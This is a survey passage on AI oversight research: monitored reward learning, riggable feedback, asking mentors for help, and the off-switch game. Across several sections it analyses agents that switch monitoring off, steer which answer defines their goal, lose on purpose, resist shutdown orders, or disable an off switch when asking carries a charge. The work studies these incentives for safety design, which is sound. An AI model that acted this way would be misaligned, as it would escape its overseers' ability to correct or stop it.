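An agent that crosses one penalty square unobserved and then asks for oversight at the goal records a total reward of 0.8, but its real total is −9.2. The successful method keeps a running average of the rewards the agent has seen for each action in each square, and uses that average whenever the agent sees ⊥ instead of a reward. An agent that received −10 for stepping on a square while observed therefore assumes the same penalty when unobserved.

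Another method learned the value of the task and the value of monitoring separately, then added them. In the grid with the button, this left the agent stuck against a wall. The task values favoured a safe path to the goal. The monitoring values did not include the penalties, so they favoured crossing the penalty squares, which ended the episode and its charges sooner.

Parisi and colleagues proved that the estimating method reaches the best policy if it keeps exploring and three conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, every reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or ⊥. The last condition fails if the monitor compresses rewards, for example by limiting them to between −1 and 1. The loss of 10 on the way to A then looks to the agent like a loss of 1, and the trip to A looks no worse than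 the trip to C. A reviewer who can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down compresses rewards in much the same way.

Even the best policy sometimes switches monitoring off. In the grid with the button, monitoring may already be on when the agent starts, and the agent loses 0.2 reward per step until it presses the button. The best policy presses it on the way to the goal. This does no harm in the model, because the agent already knows the rewards and the monitor only reveals them. But someone watching a real agent may also want to catch its mistakes or stop it, and an agent that switches monitoring off to avoid the penalty disables that oversight. Counting unseen rewards in full removes the motive to hide bad results, but an agent that is penalized for monitoring other people started still has a motive to switch it off.

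### Getting the agent to look at all

An agent can estimate unseen rewards well only if it has looked often enough. Optimistic exploration fails here much as it does in bandits, and the failure is harder to fix when looking takes several steps. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a corridor that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one at the far end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, takes the nearer one and sees ⊥ instead of its value, so it keeps collecting the small coin forever.

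Their remedy is to explore without regard to reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, and treats an action with a look and the same action without one as different combinations. It finds the combination it has tried least, *N* times so far, and heads for it if

log(*t*) / *N* > *b*,

where *t* is the number of steps taken and *b* is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it acts on what it has learned. With *b* = 1, an agent that has taken 1,000 steps seeks out any combination it has tried fewer than 7 times. After a million steps, it seeks out those it has tried fewer than 14 times. Unlike the bandit agents, this one keeps returning to every combination, at a rate that falls towards zero. To find its way there, it learns how soon each move will bring it to the chosen combination. It can always see whether it has arrived, so hidden rewards don't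 disrupt this part of its learning.

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling tested their exploration method against five others, with five kinds of monitor and 100 runs of each test. One monitor hid rewards at random, another had several experts but made only one available at a time, and another revealed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs under every monitor. Optimistic agents settled on worse policies even when the monitor imposed no penalty and just hid half of the non-zero rewards at random.

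Sometimes an agent can never see certain rewards, for instance because no supervisor works in the evening. The agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst about such rewards. Suppose one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If the agent can never see what the third path brings, it takes the gold. It may miss the treasure, but it gains nothing by seeking out actions that nobody can judge.

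A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst about every reward it hasn't seen, may never try to observe those rewards. The algorithm therefore sets some episodes aside for finding unobserved rewards, ignoring what the agent earns in them. It did better than the 2024 method in 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well in the other five. In one test, it learned to avoid squares that carried a penalty of 10 the agent could never observe, while the 2024 method kept visiting them.

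Kazemipour and colleagues also proved a limit on how many steps the agent can take while doing clearly worse than the best cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If a person responds to one request in twenty instead of all of them, the limit is twenty times as high. An agent that knew in advance how such an unreliable monitor worked needed about 30% fewer steps to learn.

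All these methods store a separate entry for each situation, which is impossible in most real tasks. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) used neural networks to estimate the unseen rewards of a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot gained 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for each step on which it asked for monitoring. With estimated rewards, it soon stopped asking and came close to the highest possible total. When the program counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot asked all the time, which is consistent with the arithmetic above for a penalty of 0.2.

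In another test, monitoring covered only half of the room, and the robot learned to water plants properly in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one reduced the robot's reward by 1. The robot had never seen that penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. It gained nothing from being unobserved, because the penalty still counted in full. It watered the cacti because its estimate of the reward was wrong, and it got no feedback in that half to correct it.

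A more cautious version trained 500 networks, drew ten at a time, and improved the robot's behaviour according to whichever of the ten gave the worst result. In the unmonitored half, this robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary version did, and it kept watering the familiar plants.

### When the answer changes the goal

In all the cases so far, the reward is already fixed when the agent looks at it. Other agents learn their goal from people while pursuing it, so a person's reply can change which reward function applies. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that such an agent may avoid asking a question even when asking has no cost.

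In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer settles the child's goal. Success is worth 10 under the banker goal and 1 under the doctor goal. In the simulated version, the agent stands on a grid with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, the father one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step lowers the agent's score by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its score is the average of what it would get under the two goals.

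Suppose the parents always agree, and the agent thinks they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". If it goes straight for the money, it expects 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asks the father and follows his advice, it gets either 9.7 or 0.7, which is 5.2 on average, so it asks.

Now suppose the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". If it asks, it can earn only 0.7. If it doesn't ask, its score remains an average over both goals, and going for the money still earns 4.9, so it takes the money without asking. Under the doctor goal, this earns −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

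The agent earns more by not asking the father, even though the question itself carries no penalty here. The short walk to him isn't the main reason, since the agent would earn 0.9 after asking and 4.9 without asking even if he stood next to it and answered at once. Adding a penalty would discourage asking further. To get the agent to ask, a designer would have to add a reward of more than 4.2 for doing so.

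A free answer never lowers an agent's expected payoff when it changes only what the agent believes about a fixed goal. Here the agent already knows what the answer will be, and hearing it replaces an easy goal with a hard one, so that rule does not apply.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Write *e*(*h*) for the average reward function that the process assigns after a complete history *h* of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if the sum

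Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*)

over all histories is the same for every policy π that the agent might follow, from any point onwards. The doctor example fails this test because asking leads to the doctor goal for certain, and not asking leaves an even mixture. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same kind of problem as feedback tampering, in which an agent influences how people train or update its reward function.

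A riggable process can also lead an agent to ask questions it already knows the answer to. Suppose it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent walks to the mother, asks her, and goes back for the money, earning 9.5. Going directly to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker goal, but the agent gets that goal only after she says "banker".

In the simpler version without a grid, Armstrong's group added a penalty of 1 for asking the mother. The agent still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9, which is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Any penalty below 9 leaves that choice unchanged. An agent that asks frequently may therefore be choosing its answers instead of learning from them. Armstrong and colleagues also mention a program that receives reward when users enter a secret password, and that nominally asks them for the password while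 telling them what it is.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

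The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function then depends only on facts about the world that the agent's behaviour doesn't change, and people's answers just help it to work out what those facts are. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ and the agent's policy plays no part in P(*R* | μ). Parents who always agree satisfy this condition, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If they may disagree, there are worlds in which the goal depends on whom the agent asks first.

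Armstrong's group also simulated that case, with each parent equally likely to say either word and the mother's word taken as correct. The agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 by its own score, but its true average was 2.45. Walking to the mother would have earned 5.0. The extra steps acted like a larger penalty for consulting the better overseer, which was enough to make the agent choose the father.

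An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and it restores the ordinary rule for free answers. The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes processes that are unriggable but influenceable as unstable and likely to break down if the agent gains extra information. For example, an agent that overhears what each parent will say can pick the parent with the convenient answer.

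### Asking what people would have said

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. In an example from Armstrong and his co-authors, an agent told to maximise whatever reward people will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own note and put it inside. If the agent is instead told to maximise what people would have written if they had never switched it on, it gains nothing by doing that, because its note doesn't change what they would have written.

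On the grid, the fixed behaviour was to walk straight to the mother, so the goal became whatever she would say. When the agent knew that she would say "doctor", it went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When it didn't know, it walked to her and asked. It asked when it needed the answer, and didn't avoid asking to escape an unwelcome reply or ask just to hear a welcome one that it could already predict.

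Designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. But people change their minds, and they may want to revise an agent's goal after it has started work. An uninfluenceable process can account for such a change only if it can distinguish what people came to want on their own from what the agent led them to want.

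*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and may be influenced by the AI system itself. Each definition either tended to allow influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too risk-averse.

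## How few questions can an agent ask and still avoid disaster?

A bandit agent learns from its mistakes by accepting a penalty to see its rewards, which doesn't help if a mistake is irreversible. If a surgical robot cuts an artery, a reward label marking the cut as bad comes too late to help much. The robot has to ask what to do before it acts. A person or stronger system that answers such questions is called a mentor.

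In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) worked out how rarely an agent can consult a mentor and still stay safe. They point out that an agent without help cannot predict whether an untried action leads to paradise or disaster.

### Survival chances multiply

In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either picks an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's payoff for the round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. It aims to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds.

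Small risks add up quickly when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of disaster in every round has a payoff of 0.999 per round, but its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it has to keep the risk down to about 1 in 100,000 per round.

Regret in this model compares the agent with the mentor:

Regret = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs).

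A regret of 1 means that the agent's chance of survival is 37% of the mentor's. In an ordinary bandit problem, a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is a good result, because the loss per round is tiny. Here it would mean almost certain disaster, so the agent's total regret has to approach zero as the run gets longer.

The agent never sees its payoffs. It can observe that no catastrophe happened, but not how likely one was. It learns only by watching what the mentor does when asked.

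### Why rare questions can be fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds as the run gets longer, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

In their proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Which action is safe varies between sections with no pattern, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

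For a run of a million rounds in which the agent asks 100 questions, the proof uses 10,000 sections, and the agent's questions cover at most 1% of them. In the rest, the agent can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. At the steepest setting the proof allows, each wrong guess carries an average risk of disaster of 1 in 40,000. That risk is negligible for a single guess, but after about 500,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of survival is roughly 4 in a million.

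If the agent asks 10,000 questions instead, the same calculation with 100,000 sections gives a chance of about 30%. In general, the worst-case regret is at least on the order of √(*T* / number of questions). This bound depends only on the share of rounds in which the agent asks, so as *T* grows, it stays the same if the agent keeps asking in 1% of rounds but grows without limit if the agent gradually stops asking.

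### Asking about the unfamiliar

An agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour has some pattern to it. The positive result needs two conditions.

The first condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For example, rules for operating on any spot larger than a certain size have VC dimension 1, because no such rule calls for operating on the smaller of two spots and leaving the larger one alone. In the negative proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs also don't crowd too heavily into any small region. If an adversary can choose every input exactly, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension,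 a stricter condition that even the simple size rules fail.

The second condition is local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. In symbols,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′),

where μ is the payoff, π(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, and *L* limits how fast the risk can change. Suppose the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and *L* is 0.02 per millimetre. Ignoring a 3.1 mm spot then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002 compared with the mentor's own choice.

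The algorithm works as follows.

1. It starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives each the same weight.
2. In each round it asks the mentor with a small fixed probability, whatever the input is. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently from the mentor.
3. If it didn't ask, it draws a candidate at random, favouring those with more weight, and takes that candidate's action as its proposal.
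4. It searches its record for inputs where the mentor chose the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the input is unfamiliar. The agent asks, copies the mentor and adds the case to its record.
5. If the distance is within the threshold, the agent carries out its proposal without asking.

The familiarity test in step 4 depends on the action as well as the input. To ignore a 3.1 mm spot without asking, the agent needs a record of the mentor ignoring a spot of about that size. A 3.1 mm spot that the mentor sent for a biopsy doesn't count. If the mentor has never ignored a spot, the agent always asks before ignoring one.

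Steps 2 and 3 limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and step 4 limits how much harm each difference can do. If the agent acts differently 40 times and adds at most 0.0001 to the risk each time, the total added risk is at most 0.004. For a longer run, the designer sets a smaller threshold. The agent then asks more questions in total but in a smaller share of rounds. As runs get longer, both that share and the agent's regret approach zero.

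### When a mistake changes everything after it

The first paper judges the agent by the inputs it actually meets. This can hide the worst kind of mistake, as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Once an agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally bad, so the mentor could do no better there. The later paper instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and lets them act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret is close to the total reward of the whole run.

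In this version, the agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The proof starts with a standard learning algorithm that sees the correct action in every round, and converts it into one that asks only in randomly chosen rounds. It then adds the familiarity test. The last step keeps the same algorithm and shows that the agent's lost reward is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model. If that regret shrinks fast enough, the average reward lost per round approaches zero.

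Avoiding disaster doesn't normally guarantee a high reward, but it does here because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including one that counts drifting into states the mentor would have avoided. An agent that is safe under all these definitions ends up in much the same states as the mentor and earns much the same reward.

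The number of questions depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The next table applies the formula from the later paper, ignoring constant factors.

| Dimensions *n* | Questions grow as | Share of rounds with a question, *T* = 1,000,000 | Rounds until that share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | *T*^(7/8) | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | *T*^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

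With ten dimensions, the agent becomes self-sufficient only in theory. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because tracking so many candidate policies takes too much computation. They suggest that examples collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent wouldn't have to cover every kind of situation by asking.

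### What the guarantees need from the mentor

The guarantees ensure only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in each round, an agent that copies it perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster for 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

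The mentor must also be available in every round and answer before the agent acts. The mentor's policy has to stay fixed, which rules out mentors who change their minds and agents that influence what the mentor will say. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar situations reliably. For this it needs a measure of distance under which similar situations carry similar risks, though it doesn't need to know *L*. Without local generalisation, no algorithm can guarantee safety, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

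If there is no mentor, an agent can still refuse to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that either carries out a policy it learned earlier or abstains for a reward of exactly zero. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting where acting has proved harmful. They proved that if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round will approach zero. A mentor's answer would keep the agent safe and also teach it something, whereas abstaining only keeps it safe.

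### Does the agent know when to ask?

A 2024 experiment tested whether a trained agent can notice unfamiliar situations in practice. It used the video game CoinRun, in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the coin is later placed elsewhere, the agent often jumps over it and keeps going right. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

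Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. Whenever it asked, a mentor chose its action for a single step. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and anything else earned nothing.

They left the cost of help out of the agent's reward because its size relative to the harm from mistakes varies so much between people and applications. They measured how often the agent reached the coin and the share of steps on which it asked for help. One rule for asking is better than another if the agent reaches the coin more often with the same amount of help.

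Five of the rules used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of the values seen in training made it ask on about 20% of steps. Across 1,000 levels, all five rules did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

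Two other rules applied an anomaly detector either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it, and these did better than the first five. However, an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as the detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many came early, before the agent had gone wrong.

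Two asking policies were trained directly on the test levels, which a designer usually can't do, to measure how much room for improvement was left. The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Both did far better than the other rules and better than the mentor playing alone. The difference in when they asked suggests that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin at all.

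Any familiarity test has a serious problem if the agent represents two different screens identically. The distance between them is then zero, so the agent won't ask however low the threshold is. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent measures distance correctly.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trains the agent on levels where the two goals conflict. This requires designers to have such levels before deployment, and the paper cites the CoinRun experiment as an example of what to try when they don't.

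### A successor that charges for help

Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that does subtract points for help (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). The agent can hand control to an expert and take it back at any step. Each step under the expert's control lowers the score by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help lowers the score by 0.05 points. At α = 1, an agent that leaves the whole task to the expert scores about zero.

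The benchmark covers 19 environments, including CoinRun, other games and simulated robot tasks. The agent can't consult the expert during training, so the researchers had to use simulation to choose its rule for when to ask. They trained a weaker version of the agent, used the full version as the expert, and kept the rule that scored best across several values of α.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, policies for asking that were trained directly under test conditions did much better than the best ordinary method, so the ordinary methods still have a lot of room to improve. The researchers note that a fixed charge for help is a simplification, because the cost often depends on the situation and the moment.

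An agent that fails a level in these games loses some points and starts another level. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent balances asking for help against making ordinary mistakes, which is different from avoiding a single fatal mistake.

### What would change if the mentor's help had a price?

In both theoretical papers, the designer decides in advance when the agent asks, and counts its questions separately from its regret. Asking never lowers the agent's reward, so the agent gains nothing by staying silent. A penalty for each question would combine the two objectives. Plaut and colleagues mention combining them, but say it is unclear how to set the trade-off.

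Suppose a designer removes the built-in rule and has the agent maximise its reward after charges. In each round, the agent runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe if it acts alone and no risk if it asks. It gets 1,000 points for surviving all 1,000 rounds. A catastrophe ends the run, and the agent then receives no more points or charges. An agent that never asks earns 368 points on average. If each question carries a charge of 0.5 points, asking in every round earns 500 points for certain, and no other plan earns more on average.

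At a charge of 0.7, asking every time earns only 300 points. The agent's best plan is now to act alone for the first 571 rounds and ask in the remaining 429. This plan has an expected score of 395 points and a 56% chance of survival. The agent delays asking because an early catastrophe would spare it the later charges. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to consult stronger models for a fixed charge, warns that an agent also learns to consult too late if training gives less weight to later rewards, because success at the end of the task then counts for less than the immediate charge.

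If 0.7 and 1,000 match the actual burden of a question and value of survival to people, this plan is also the best one for them. But it no longer guarantees that the risk will approach zero, and it is only as good as the number the designer assigns to a catastrophe. In a long enough run, the total charges can exceed any fixed number. With one dimension, the algorithm from the later paper asks about 32,000 questions in a million rounds. At a charge of 1 point per question, that totals about 32,000 points, so an agent that loses 10,000 points in a catastrophe would prefer the catastrophe to asking all those questions. This is less of a problem if the agent keeps earning new reward in every round it survives, because the charges then become small compared with the reward at stake.

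An agent that learns from experience may also learn to stop asking, because it observes every charge for asking but not the risk of acting alone. If it acts alone for 500 rounds at a risk of 0.1% each, there is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong. In those runs, acting alone earns more than asking, so training reinforces it. Training would be especially likely to discourage the random questions in step 2, because their benefit comes in later rounds.

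Charging an agent for questions can also lead it to wait for evidence of trouble before asking. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent searches for an answer itself and decides after each failed search whether to ask a person. In one example, it asks at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after three failures if the fee is 8, and after six if it is 60. Failed searches only take time in that model, but an agent that waited for failed actions might not survive the first one.

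A designer can penalize an agent for asking and still give it a strict rule for when to ask. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that sorts users' requests into categories. For each request, the agent either asks an expert for the right category, which lowers its score, or guesses without feedback. The paper's cautious algorithm ignores the size of the penalty and guesses only when a request lies between earlier ones that the expert put in the same category. If the expert gave the same label at 2 and at 5 on a scale, the agent uses that label at 3 without asking, but it asks at 6. The agent never guesses wrong, because each category covers a region without gaps or dents.

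In one dimension, the cautious algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case. With more dimensions, the agent needs far more rounds to learn where the categories lie, around *e*²⁰ (485 million) for 20 dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added a setting that lets the agent guess more often and accept some errors. This version did better than the earlier methods they tested on real question-answering data, where a wrong guess could do only limited harm. It would be dangerous if a single wrong guess could be irreversible.

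## What does a charge for asking do to the off-switch game?

Unlike an agent that consults a mentor by a built-in rule, an agent that decides for itself needs a reason to ask. It may also have a reason to stop people from interfering, because it can't achieve most goals once somebody has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) showed in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent unsure of what people want can gain by leaving its off switch alone and asking before it acts, but their proof assumes that asking is free.

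### The game when asking is free

The agent is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room for someone. The action is worth *U* to that person, and *U* is negative if the action does harm. The person knows *U*, but the agent knows only how likely each value is. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the person, so both receive the same payoff. The agent has three options.

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling the off switch. The payoff is *U*.
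2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of *U*, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

The third option is a question. A rational person says yes when *U* is zero or more and no when it is negative. Asking therefore pays whichever is larger, *U* or 0, written max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, whatever *U* turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

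E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the expected payoff of asking, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. So asking is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the agent thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, because the person will then sometimes overrule what the agent would have done.

The agent's gain from asking depends on what it would have done otherwise. If E[*U*] is positive, it would have acted, and the gain is E[max(−*U*, 0)], the expected loss that the person prevents by saying no. If E[*U*] is negative, it would have switched itself off, and the gain is E[max(*U*, 0)], the expected benefit it would have missed.

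*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's. An assistant thinks that a hotel booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user says yes 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel, and booking without asking is worth 40, while asking is worth 40.5. The gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5, but asking is still worthwhile if it is free.

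The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about *U*. If the agent expected to be switched off at random, its expected payoff from waiting would be a weighted average of E[*U*] and 0, which is never higher than the larger of the two. The agent would therefore have no reason to keep its off switch working.

### Adding the charge

With a charge *c*, asking is worth E[max(*U*, 0)] − *c*. When E[*U*] is positive, the agent asks only if

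E[max(−*U*, 0)] > *c*,

that is, if the expected loss it avoids by asking exceeds the charge. This is the one-line rule for a single decision again, with the harm to the person as the error loss.

Suppose an agent is considering an action that has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Asking is worth 9 before any charge, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Asking therefore adds 2, so the agent asks if the charge is 1 but acts without asking if the charge is 3.

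The next table keeps the same two outcomes and varies the agent's estimate of the chance of harm.

| Charge *c* | Agent acts alone if the chance of harm is | Agent asks if it is | Agent switches itself off if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | anything in between | 100% |
| 1 | below 5% | 5% to 90% | above 90% |
| 3 | below 15% | 15% to 70% | above 70% |
| 7 | below 33% | never | above 33% |

A charge therefore affects pessimistic agents too. At a charge of 3, an agent that sees an 80% chance of harm switches itself off instead of proposing the action, which had a 20% chance of being worth 10. This loses a possible benefit but endangers nobody. The second column shows the dangerous case, where the agent goes ahead with an action it knows may do harm.

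In this game, the only way to act without asking is to bypass the person. A large enough charge for asking therefore gives the agent a reason to disable its off switch, even though the designer only wanted fewer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a designer could also penalize the agent for disabling the switch. Only the difference between the two amounts would then affect its choice. With a charge of 3 for asking and a penalty of 2 for disabling the switch, the agent gets 6 by asking and 5 by bypassing the person, so it goes back to asking.

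### When the agent underestimates the harm

If the agent lowers its estimate of the chance of harm from 10% to 2%, acting is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8. Asking then adds only 0.4, so a charge of 1 is enough to stop the agent from asking.

Whether the agent should stay silent depends on the real chance of harm. The table assumes that a question lowers the person's payoff by 1, so the designer has set the charge correctly.

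| Real chance of harm | Average value if the agent acts | Average value if it asks, less the human's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 6.0 |

The agent acts on its own estimate of 2%, so it doesn't ask in any of the three rows. Compared with asking, this leaves the person 0.6 better off per decision if the estimate is right and 5 worse off if the real chance is 30%.

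When questions are free, this mistake does no damage. The agent still asks at an estimate of 2%, or even 0.01%, and the person still blocks the harmful action. Free questions protect people from an agent's bad estimates as long as the agent keeps some doubt, but a charge removes that protection whenever the estimate falls below the threshold.

A designer could try to compensate by making the agent more doubtful than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the agent first receives a noisy signal of what the person wants. More doubt strengthened the agent's incentive to wait, but the game produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence. The loss from excess doubt was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from, because it often proposed the wrong one. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct,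 while an underconfident agent will be ineffective.

### More rounds, human mistakes and costly feedback

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxed three assumptions of the original off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. The off-switch game belongs to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a family of games in which a human and an agent share a goal that only the human knows.

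In Freedman and Gleave's first variation, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey, since it has learned that the action is bad and has nothing else to do. With 99 rounds left, it does better by staying on, doing nothing this round and proposing the other action in the next. It disobeys the order to shut down, though it never carries out the action the human rejected. They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal and leaves the agent running. If the human chooses shutdown even though "wait" was available, the agent can infer that its other action isn't worth proposing either.

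More rounds also make an answer more valuable, as they did for reward labels. If the second action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, asking permission to use it is worth 0.5 in a single round. If 99 rounds are left and permission lasts, asking is worth 49.5. A charge of 1 would stop the agent from asking in a single round but would barely matter over 99. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), both sides learn over repeated rounds, and the agent need not be unsure of people's preferences.

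The second variation allows for human mistakes. Suppose the person in the running example gives the wrong reply 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 8.1 − 0.2 = 7.9 instead of 9, so the gain over acting without asking falls from 2 to 0.9. The mistakes reduce the value of asking as much as a charge of 1.1 would. If the designer also adds a charge of 1, the agent stops asking, although it would still ask a person who made no mistakes.

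Sometimes an agent should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their model, people make more mistakes when little is at stake: they approve an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which an agent stops deferring to such a person. If its beliefs about *U* form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when

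|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

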